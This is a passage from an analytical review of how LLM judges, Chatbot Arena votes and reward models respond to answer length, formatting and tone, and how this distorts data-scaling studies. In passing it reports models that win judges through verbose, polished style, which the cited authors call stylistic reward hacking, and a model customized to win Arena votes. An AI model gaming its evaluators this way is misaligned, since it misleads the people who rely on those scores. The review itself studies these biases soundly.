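The raw win rates are within about five points of the human ones, while the length-controlled rates differ from them by 7 to 24 points. The human raters may also have favored longer answers, so their choices aren't a perfect measure of content. But length alone was not enough to win, since GPT-4's answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won.

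These results are compatible with the closer match to Chatbot Arena, because how much of the length effect is bias depends on why the lengths differ. Hu's team varied the length of one model's answers, and asking for more detail probably added real content. The leaderboard compared models from many developers, some of whom may have trained their models to write more because AlpacaEval rewarded it.

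The correction also fails when something else makes answers both short and bad. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised it to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. The example is artificial, but a model trained on very little data might also stop too early on prompts it can't handle, and the correction would then discount some of its failures.

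### Ways to separate content from length bias

One reply is to report both win rates. If the judge favors length and the added text is useful on the whole, the true effect should lie between them. The range may be wide, and these bounds don't hold for judges that penalize length.

Another option is to estimate the bias from answers that have the same content but different lengths. Padding tests do this by adding words without information, and a study could in principle subtract only the effect measured this way. It would have to measure that effect with its own judge. Counting the correct and useful statements in each answer would more directly measure how much of the length effect comes from content, but it would take more work.

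A third approach changes the reference answers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each prompt, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with the reference in its own range. They tested Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a reward model. DPO lengthened the 7B model's answers from an average of 204 words to 283.

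| Model size | DPO's gain, ordinary reference | DPO's gain, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain in points remains after matching. But all the win rates are low, which compresses differences in points, and in log-odds only 53% to 67% of the gain remains. By either measure, preference training did more than lengthen the answers. Matching still doesn't give full credit for useful length, because a model that learns to write more is then compared with a fuller reference answer.

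### Training settings and the winning dataset

Even if the effect of length were settled, the comparison between LIMA and Alpaca's longest answers would depend on the training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, trained Llama-2-7B on each set with 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. GPT-4o compared the two models on three sets of prompts. The paper lists five combinations with which one could report that Alpaca's longest answers are better, and two with which one could report that LIMA is better.

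The settings also had large effects when the dataset stayed the same. On 180 prompts, the LIMA-trained model with the least successful settings won 27 times and lost 146 against the same model with the baseline settings. That result is much more lopsided than the 46.3% to 28.3% split between the two datasets in the original study.

Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. When they did so, Alpaca's longest answers were arguably still ahead, in agreement with Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore length, but the comparison did not separately control for length, so the better settings may also have produced longer answers.

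The best combinations for Llama-2-7B used 15 passes over the data, whereas most of the earlier studies Moon and colleagues surveyed used only three to train it on 1,000 examples. With a common batch size of 128, three passes give the model about 24 updates on 1,000 examples and about 1,200 on 52,000. A study that kept the number of passes fixed could therefore undertrain the model on its smallest dataset, as may have happened in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

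## SOS-Bench, where dataset size predicts benchmark scores but not the judge's score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue in *Style Outweighs Substance* that LLM judges respond mainly to how an answer comes across, including its length, tone, layout and apparent confidence. They also compared models fine-tuned on many public datasets. Models trained on larger datasets tended to score higher on benchmarks with known answers, but not on Arena-Hard. A team that relied on Arena-Hard alone could therefore conclude that the amount of data matters little.

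### Five ratings and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's usual judging instructions with a list of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared two answers on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers told the judge to keep the criteria separate and not to favor longer answers, but they didn't rank the criteria by importance.

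The tested models included several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, its base model, some GPT models and OPT-125M. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
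| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style more weight than correctness or safety. But the judge produced the five ratings and the verdict in the same reply, and the correctness rating is only the judge's estimate. A judge that favored an answer for any reason could have rated it higher on several criteria.

An appendix to the paper suggests that this happened. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o to find a few dimensions underlying the larger set of ratings. The correctness, completeness and style ratings all depended about equally on the largest factor. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style ratings. Because these two ratings overlap so much, we can't tell from their correlations with the verdict which one produced it.

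Under the style criterion, the judge is supposed to reward varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and mark down generic introductions and unnecessary lists. Yet a sample answer from the highest-scoring fine-tuned model opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and continues with one list after another. If the judge gave such answers high marks for style, those marks probably reflected general approval of the answers.

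The safety figure is simpler to explain, because most models received nearly identical safety scores, and a score that barely varies can't account for much. The scores may be so similar because few of Arena-Hard's demanding prompts raise safety issues.

### Sarcasm, brevity and one false statement

A second experiment gives more direct evidence because it changed the answers but not the judge's instructions. Feuer and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the same high-scoring model's answers in three ways. For a fourth version, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves. GPT-4o mini was also the judge.

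| Change to the answers | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized rudeness seven times as heavily as a false statement, which few developers would want, but the sarcastic answers were also changed more than the false ones. In the paper's example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. The false version alters one bullet point in a long plan, advising the user to make sure the data is *not* normalized. The sarcastic version has jeers in almost every line and drops some of the specific software suggestions. The short answers lost useful content as well as words, because the instructions for them called for removing tips and code comments.

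Sarcasm also broke an explicit rule in the judge's instructions to use a friendly tone. Repetitive vocabulary broke the same style rule but lowered the score the least, so "style" is too broad a term for what affected the score. None of the rewrites made an answer unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show that judges put style ahead of safety.

The judge also did not reward every sign of authority. When the team took another model's answers and added references to them, the score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

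The small penalty for an error matters most when comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Suppose more training data removes one such error from every answer and changes nothing else. Reversing a 13% loss would raise a win rate from about 35% to 40%. With 500 prompts and independent results, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so a substantial gain in accuracy could be mistaken for noise.

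### What SOS-Bench measures

SOS-Bench, short for Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark, combines 19 existing benchmarks into three scores. The benchmarks contain 152,380 questions and prompts in total, all with known answers or automatic checks.

| Score | Items | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), reasoning, science, math, code |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval and part of LiveBench |
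| Safety | 129,090 | Social bias, harmful requests, toxic text |

Larger tests count for more in each score. BBQ, a set of 58,500 questions about social stereotypes, makes up 45% of the safety score, so that score depends more on multiple-choice questions about bias than on whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Another safety test counts wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects as safe, so a model can score higher by knowing less about those subjects.

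Feuer and colleagues use the three scores to represent honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They concede that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argue that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. Even so, a model can know a fact and still tell the user something false. It can also honestly admit that it doesn't know, which counts as a failure when answers are scored for accuracy. Much of the "world knowledge" score comes from math, coding and reasoning problems, so it is better read as a measure of capability than of honesty.

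### Size across public datasets

Feuer and colleagues plotted these scores against dataset size for versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on public datasets. All three scores rose with size, instruction following most of all. They report that dataset size and prompt variety predicted the scores better than the data selection method did, contrary to LIMA's conclusion. Dataset size did not predict the judge's score on Arena-Hard. Mistral-7B models showed the same trends with weaker correlations.

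The SOS-Bench comparison is observational. Dong and colleagues varied the amount of data by training on fractions of one dataset, but each point here is a different dataset, with its own authors, topics and answer quality. Larger datasets may also cover more kinds of request, or have better answers because their makers had more resources.

Training length also varied with dataset size. The team's own Llama models trained for two passes or 10,000 updates, whichever came first, on 8,192-token sequences that each packed in several examples. A dataset like LIMA, with about 750,000 tokens, fills only 92 of these sequences, so two passes would give at most about 180 updates, and far fewer with an ordinary batch size. Moon and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from 1,000 examples with 15 passes. If the smallest datasets were undertrained, the benefit of size would look greater than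 it is.

Some of the models came from other laboratories, and their training settings were not always available. To check how much this mattered, the team compared models trained on the same data. Its own UltraChat model averaged 18.5 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of objective tests, while Princeton's averaged 14.1. The team's Tulu 2 model averaged 21.9, so at least in this case, changing who trained the model made a larger difference (4.4 points) than changing the dataset (3.4 points).

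The evidence for prompt variety comes from a comparison of general and specialized datasets.

| Training data | Examples | Coding | Math | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel (general) | 4 million | 18.6 | 10.7 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (general) | 3 million | 18.3 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Replete Coder (code) | 2.83 million | 5.3 | 7.3 | 35.4 |
| Numina-CoT (math) | 860,000 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 29.2 |
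| Tulu-Human (general) | 106,000 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 35.2 |

On coding, the general mixtures did much better than a large set devoted to code. Math fits the claim less well, because Numina-CoT, with less than a quarter of Bagel's examples, scored higher than Bagel and about as high as Llama 3 Instruct. Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, also had preference training in addition to fine-tuning on demonstrations. On language tasks, Tulu-Human nearly matched Replete Coder with a twenty-seventh of the data, so size alone predicts scores poorly when datasets differ this much.

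### Tulu and Magpie

The Tulu and Magpie datasets show how sharply the judge's scores and the benchmark scores can differ. The Tulu mixture combines older collections with both human-written and model-written answers. For Magpie, a chat model generated both the prompts and the answers. In the rows marked DPO, the model then trained on about 60,000 preference comparisons.

| Training data | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
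|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Tulu | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu + DPO | 390,000 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie + DPO | 510,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Before DPO, the Tulu model beat the Magpie model on all three benchmark scores, by more than sampling error in the questions would explain. Feuer and colleagues define one model as better aligned than another if it scores higher on all three, so by their definition the Tulu model is better aligned. But the Magpie model scored four times as high as the Tulu model on Arena-Hard. If those scores are win rates against the same reference, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the judge would pick Magpie's answers over Tulu's about 83% of the time.

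The contrast does not support the claim about size. Magpie is the largest of the three fine-tuning sets, yet UltraChat, with fewer than half as many examples, led it on instruction following and safety. Among these three, the content of the data evidently outweighed its size on the benchmarks too. (UltraChat's Arena-Hard score is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 4.4 for what appears to be the same model.)

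Magpie may have done well with the judge because its answers come from a single chat model and teach one uniform, polished style, while a mixture of older collections teaches several. Feuer and colleagues describe the high-scoring fine-tuned models as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and call this stylistic reward hacking. Magpie's answers may also have been more useful for Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts, which the benchmarks don't cover.

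Adding preference data made the judge's score and the benchmark scores diverge even more. DPO raised Arena-Hard by 8 points for the Tulu model and 23 for the Magpie model, while world knowledge fell by one or two points. Both Arena-Hard gains equal about 1.15 in log-odds, so the difference in points comes from the scale. Safety improved by 5 points for Magpie and barely changed for Tulu. The same 60,000 comparisons therefore appear to give a very large return on Arena-Hard and a small loss on world knowledge.

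### The case for judges

Arena-Hard predicts human preferences well, as its developers intended. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 94.1% with Chatbot Arena across 20 leading models. For pairs of models, Arena-Hard agreed with human votes 89.1% of the time after accounting for statistical uncertainty, compared with 26.1% for MT-Bench.

Feuer and colleagues also found that Arena-Hard correlated fairly closely with Chatbot Arena, at 0.81 across eight models. It correlated less with two collections of academic benchmarks, LiveBench (0.51) and HELM (0.40), though with only eight models the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.30 to 0.89. Chatbot Arena's human votes also correlated only moderately with LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68). Replacing the judge would therefore not remove all of the disagreement, because part of it is between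 the benchmarks and people.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people value. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, although critical of Chatbot Arena, credits it with capturing open-ended uses that earlier tests miss and with the potential to change as models improve. SOS-Bench doesn't test whether a cover letter is persuasive or an explanation suits a beginner, so the Magpie model could be the better writing assistant even if it answers fewer factual questions correctly.

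But agreement with voters can't rule out style bias, because voters may share the bias, as the crowd workers who rated ChatGPT's imitators probably did. Chatbot Arena's operators have tried to measure how much style affects the votes.

### Style-adjusted Arena rankings

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the regression behind the site's rankings: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

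P(A beats B) = logistic[*β*_A − *β*_B + Σ *γ*_k *z*_k]

where *β* is a model's strength, *z*_k is the difference between the two answers in feature *k*, and *γ*_k is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates *β* and *γ* together. For length, the difference is relative:

*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap therefore gives a much larger *z* between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02).

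In a hypothetical case, two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 200 tokens, so *z* is 0.5. If *γ* for length is 0.6, the longer answer gains 0.3 in log-odds and wins 57% of the votes. The ordinary ranking counts that advantage as model strength, while the adjusted ranking attributes it to length.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less.

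The three researchers point out that their analysis is observational, so it can't separate useful length from padding, and neither can AlpacaEval's length correction. They planned to address this with randomized trials of length and formatting.

Later versions cover more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive, after newer models had become more emotionally expressive. LMArena, now called Arena, warns that a positive tone may correlate with real quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long each answer takes to load.

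According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to the unadjusted formula for its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it corrected votes from a new type of comparison for voters' preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

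Developers can also train models specifically to win votes. In April 2025, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental Llama 4 model was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena-Hard's official setup now includes style adjustment, but Feuer and colleagues used the original version. Rescoring the same answers with the adjustment would show how much of Magpie's lead over Tulu came from length and formatting, though it would not correct for differences in tone.

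### Style bias in newer judges

Controlled tests show the effect of formatting more clearly than correlations do. *Judging the Judges* gives judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bold text and lists. It measures formatting bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so a judge without this bias scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The order of the answers had almost no effect on any of these judges.

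Readers may find formatted text easier to use, so some preference for it could be reasonable. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to measure the human preference precisely, but the strongest judge preferences are well above 57%.

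Tone still affects LLM judges in 2026. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to math and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reacted at least as strongly as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Position bias, however, had nearly disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the current models' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

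Tone also swayed typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer without writing text. Tone was the strongest bias the study found in them. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

These results have the same weakness as the sarcasm experiment. The better and worse answers were both correct and differed in clarity, and an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that certain rewrites made the answers worse. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same answers could settle the question.

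Telling a judge to put accuracy first may not change the result either. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts on coding and math. Making factual and technical accuracy the main criterion, ahead of helpfulness, changed the total score by about half a point, which is within the margin of error. The judge may not have followed the new instructions, but it may also have been checking accuracy already, or the two models may have been about equally accurate. Repeating the test with the Tulu and Magpie models, whose benchmark scores are known to differ, would help distinguish these explanations.

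When a judge only marks answers right or wrong, its instructions affect its strictness more than its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on 600 question-and-answer pairs. Accuracy rarely changed much with the design, but detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching judges changed leniency by as much as 56.1 points. If a team switched judges between evaluating a model trained on a small amount of alignment data and one trained on a large amount, the change in leniency could hide a real gain or create a false one.

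Yorke ran the default setup three times in one day on the same answers and got total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. The tested model placed 11th, 7th and 11th in a ranking of 28 models. Between two of the runs, the outcome changed on about a fifth of the prompts, mostly those where the judge had shown little preference. The changes went in both directions and largely canceled out in the total.

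## Human preference comparisons in Llama 2 and WorldPM

Most of the studies so far varied the number of demonstrations. Developers usually use preference comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer, and then use the reward model to train the chat model. They can therefore plot the reward model's accuracy against the number of comparisons without testing the chat model.

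The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 reward models was still rising after more than a million human comparisons. Alibaba trained a reward model called WorldPM on 15 million pairs of forum answers. As the training data grew, WorldPM kept getting better at spotting flawed and incorrect answers, but not at predicting which answers people or GPT-4 preferred.

### Meta's 27,540 demonstrations

*Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version of its open model. The team began with public instruction data, but results improved notably when it set aside millions of those examples and used several thousand better ones from its own annotators. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result.

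The team also checked 180 examples by hand, comparing human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's. The model's answers were often as good, which suggested that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing them.

That inspection looked at one model trained on one amount of data, so the result would have been much the same whether returns had flattened at 10,000 demonstrations or would have continued to 50,000. It showed that the writers were no longer clearly better than the model, so more of their answers probably would have added little in the qualities a reader notices. More demonstrations might still have helped with rare requests or difficult math, which 180 examples can barely cover. The switch was still a sensible spending decision, because an annotator who can't write a better poem than the model can still choose the better of two.

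### A million comparisons and a rising curve

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose one. They also rated their preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in this way, about 50 for each demonstration. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety by minimizing

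loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected − *m*)

where *r* is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function. Without *m*, σ gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins. The margin *m* is larger when the annotator's preference was stronger, which pushes the two scores further apart.

Meta then trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset and measured how often they picked the annotators' choice in held-out comparisons. Accuracy generally rose with data and model size and had not leveled off, so Meta concluded that more annotation would bring further gains. The evidence for collecting more comparisons therefore covered a range of dataset sizes, while the case for stopping demonstrations rested on a manual check at one size.

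Along the curve, more data also meant newer data, because annotators worked in weekly batches and compared answers from the latest chat models. Meta did this because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data. The test sets pooled 1,000 held-out comparisons from each batch. If Meta scored every point on these pooled sets, the reward models trained on little data were tested partly on answers from chat models newer than any in their training data. Some of the rise would then come from newer comparisons rather than more of them. Training on random samples of different sizes from the final dataset would have separated the two effects.

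Average accuracy also depends on how many close pairs a test set contains. The table gives each final reward model's accuracy on its own test set.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

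The helpfulness model was only 63% accurate overall, but it did well on pairs where annotators had a strong preference. Annotators also agreed with each other more on those pairs. Meta considered accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the chat model.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for the chat model

Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the chat model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where it didn't. They trained judge models to choose between short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But when the judges' choices were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak quality in seven of eight matched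 settings. Partly trained reasoning judges also sometimes produced better story-writing models than later, more accurate versions of the same judges.

A 32B model judged the quality of the stories without reasoning, as the winning judges had, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that a judge's rising accuracy doesn't guarantee better output from the model it is used to train.

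A flat curve can also mislead. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used image captions and no human preference labels. Two reward models in the paper tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether captions described things that weren't in the image.

### Fifteen million pairs from a forum

Annotators could hardly produce ten times as many comparisons as Meta's, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took the preferences for *WorldPM* from votes on Stack Exchange. They paired two replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. In trials, pairs only one or two votes apart trained a model about as well as pairs 11 or more votes apart.

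WorldPM trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each preference pair once. The test score was the average loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the preferred answer. Lower is better, and guessing gives a loss of 0.69. All 12 test sets consisted of pairs of answers, so the scores measure how well the models recognize good answers, not how well they write them.

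| Kind of test | What separates the two answers | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | One has an inserted error, or reads well but is off-topic or incomplete | Fell at every model size |
| Objective (6 sets) | One is correct, in math, code, knowledge or instruction following | Fell on all sets at 72B, weakly on two sets at 7B and on none at 1.5B |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred one | Soon leveled off or rose at every size |

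Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial and objective judgments improve with scale and that subjective ones don't. The improvement on objective tests depends on model size. On the harder tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's loss rose with more training data. A team that trained only 7B models might have concluded that forum votes can't teach a model to recognize a correct answer to a hard question.

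The subjective result needs careful interpretation because loss can rise without any drop in accuracy. Suppose a model picks the preferred answer 65% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.65 if it gives each of its choices a probability of 65%, but about 0.87, which is worse than guessing, if it gives them 90%. More training could therefore raise the loss just by making the model more confident. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the subjective results still didn't improve with training when the team rescaled the scores to fit the test labels in a later analysis.

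### How the team tested for style

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective labels partly reflected a taste for long or heavily formatted answers, a bias also common in LLM judges. They fitted

*R* = *αD* + Σ *β*_k *z*_k

to the labels in each test set. *D* is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, and the *z*_k are the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, the same four features as in Chatbot Arena's first style adjustment. If adding the style terms lowers the loss, style helps to predict the labels in ways the reward model missed.

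Accounting for style made a substantial difference for the Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, which grew with training and model size. With this adjustment, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help, which the team calls an open question.

The trained annotators' labels come from HelpSteer2, a dataset with written guidelines and several annotators per item. Adding style terms barely changed the results on this set, yet its curve was flat too, so length and formatting can't explain all three flat curves. Tone, which the team didn't control for, might explain some of the remaining flatness.

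The reward models became less dependent on style. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, accuracy was 82% very early in training and stayed about there. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter reply, accuracy started at 57% and kept rising with the amount of data. Early on, the models had apparently learned little more than that voters tend to prefer longer replies. Most of the later progress came on pairs where the shorter reply was preferred, and that progress adds little to scores on a test whose labels favor length.

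WorldPM tested reward models by having them choose the best of 256 generated answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. As training continued, the models chose shorter answers. With the 72B reward model, AlpacaEval scores peaked after 0.6 million training pairs, while Arena-Hard scores improved until 10 million. Results on the three subjective label sets leveled off at around 3 million. The apparent plateau therefore came about 17 times later on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, although the reward model and its training data were the same.

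The WorldPM paper attributes the gap between the suites to the judges' instructions. Arena-Hard's judge must consider whether an answer is concise, while AlpacaEval's is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective. This fits the shorter answers, but the suites also use different prompts. Giving both judges the same instructions would test the explanation.

### How disagreement caps accuracy

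Another possible explanation is that people disagree about the answers, so no model could predict their choices much better. Let *q* be the share of annotators who hold the majority view on a pair. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If two annotators agree 75% of the time and every comparison is equally divisive, the probability *q* that an annotator chooses the response most annotators prefer is about 0.85. A perfect predictor of the majority view would then match an individual annotator's label only about 85% of the time.

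The cap is lower when disagreement is concentrated in some pairs. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. They again agree 75% of the time, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The perfect predictor gets every unanimous pair right and half the others, so it also scores 75%. In general, if annotators agree at rate *A*, the cap lies between *A* and (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

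By the same calculation, disagreement alone doesn't flatten the curve. If *q* is 0.85 and a model improves from matching the majority on 70% of pairs to matching it on 80%, its score on individual labels rises from about 64% to 71%. Disagreement shrinks the gain by about three-tenths, but the curve flattens completely only if the model is near the cap or has stopped improving.

WorldPM probably scored well below the cap. In a trial with 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, its 7B model chose the Arena voters' preferred answer 62.8% of the time. Two 8B reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored 77.3% and 79.8% on the same benchmark. Their training pairs came from more than 40 public sources and may have included votes from the same website, which would have given them an advantage. Even so, models can evidently predict the voters' choices well over 63% of the time.

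Some of the labels are also wrong. One Arena user asked for a proof or disproof that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The voter preferred a false proof to a correct counterexample, but WorldPM scored the counterexample higher. On such a pair, a reward model loses accuracy by preferring the correct answer. Wang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such votes are.

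People can also disagree without either being mistaken. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the disagreement in human preference datasets to causes such as unclear requests and differences in response style. If a prompt doesn't specify how long an answer should be, two people can reasonably choose differently. A reward model given the identity of the person choosing could therefore exceed the cap that applies to a single model for everyone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a method for estimating each user's preferences separately kept improving with more data and larger models on PRISM, a human preference dataset.

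The cap is hard to estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies a similar problem with emotion labels, warns that having few annotations per item biases estimates of how much annotators disagree. A test set with one vote per pair, as in Chatbot Arena, can't show by itself how much of the error is unavoidable.

### A real limit, or different people's preferences

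Accuracy on WorldPM's validation set of held-out Stack Exchange votes rose with both training data and model size. This is the main evidence against the possibility that the flat curves reflect a real limit on learning subjective preferences from more data. The models kept getting better at predicting the preferences of people like those who supplied the training data, but not those of Arena voters, HelpSteer2 annotators or GPT-4. Meta also measured its curve on held-out comparisons by its own annotators, so the two projects conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

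This evidence isn't decisive. People on Stack Exchange often vote for correct technical answers, so part of the gain on held-out votes may come from the same ability that the objective tests measure.

Fine-tuning gives a second reason to doubt a hard limit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B reward models on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 comparisons. The models' style-adjusted accuracy on Arena votes was 66.7% with prior WorldPM training and 64.8% without it. With 800,000 comparisons from another source, the difference shrank to 0.8 points. WorldPM had apparently learned something relevant to subjective preferences that its flat curves didn't show, and a small amount of more suitable data made it usable. A 32B chat model scored 78.1 on Alibaba's internal creative-writing test when trained using a reward model with WorldPM training, and 73.5 when trained using one without.

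The best-supported explanation for the flat curves is therefore that the forum's voters differ from the test sets' annotators in style and probably in other respects. Disagreement lowers the scores and makes gains harder to see. A more direct test would be to train models on increasingly large samples of Arena votes and measure their accuracy on held-out Arena pairs with several votes each.

### Later evidence on preference data

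Liu and colleagues see their results as partly in line with WorldPM's. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve their starting model's average score across reward-model benchmarks, but curated pairs kept helping as the dataset grew. Curation combined human checks with language models that followed human-labeled examples.

How carefully annotators worked also mattered. Labels raised the average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each item and could use search engines and other tools. This comparison covered one round of curation, but it suggests that adding careful judgments may still help after adding quick ones stops helping.

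Random errors in the training labels seem to do less damage. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward model performance stayed about the same until 30% to 40% of the labels had been reversed. But a consistent difference in taste between the training and test labels doesn't average out as the dataset grows.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, removed that difference by using one 70B reward model both to label the training pairs and to score the results. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers, and measured how much the 70B model's score improved. The gain followed

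gain = *a* + *b* √(log *M*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are constants. With natural logarithms, √(log *M*) rises by 0.68 between 600 and 30,000 comparisons and by 0.34 between 30,000 and 300,000. The last 270,000 comparisons therefore bring half as much as the previous 29,400. On an ordinary axis this looks much like a plateau, although each doubling still helps.

The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow, continuing rise. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts grew with the dataset, from two to 1,000. Some of the gain may come from this wider range of prompts. The labels did not come from people, and the researchers leave a test with human preferences to future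 work.

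## What a valid dose-response study requires

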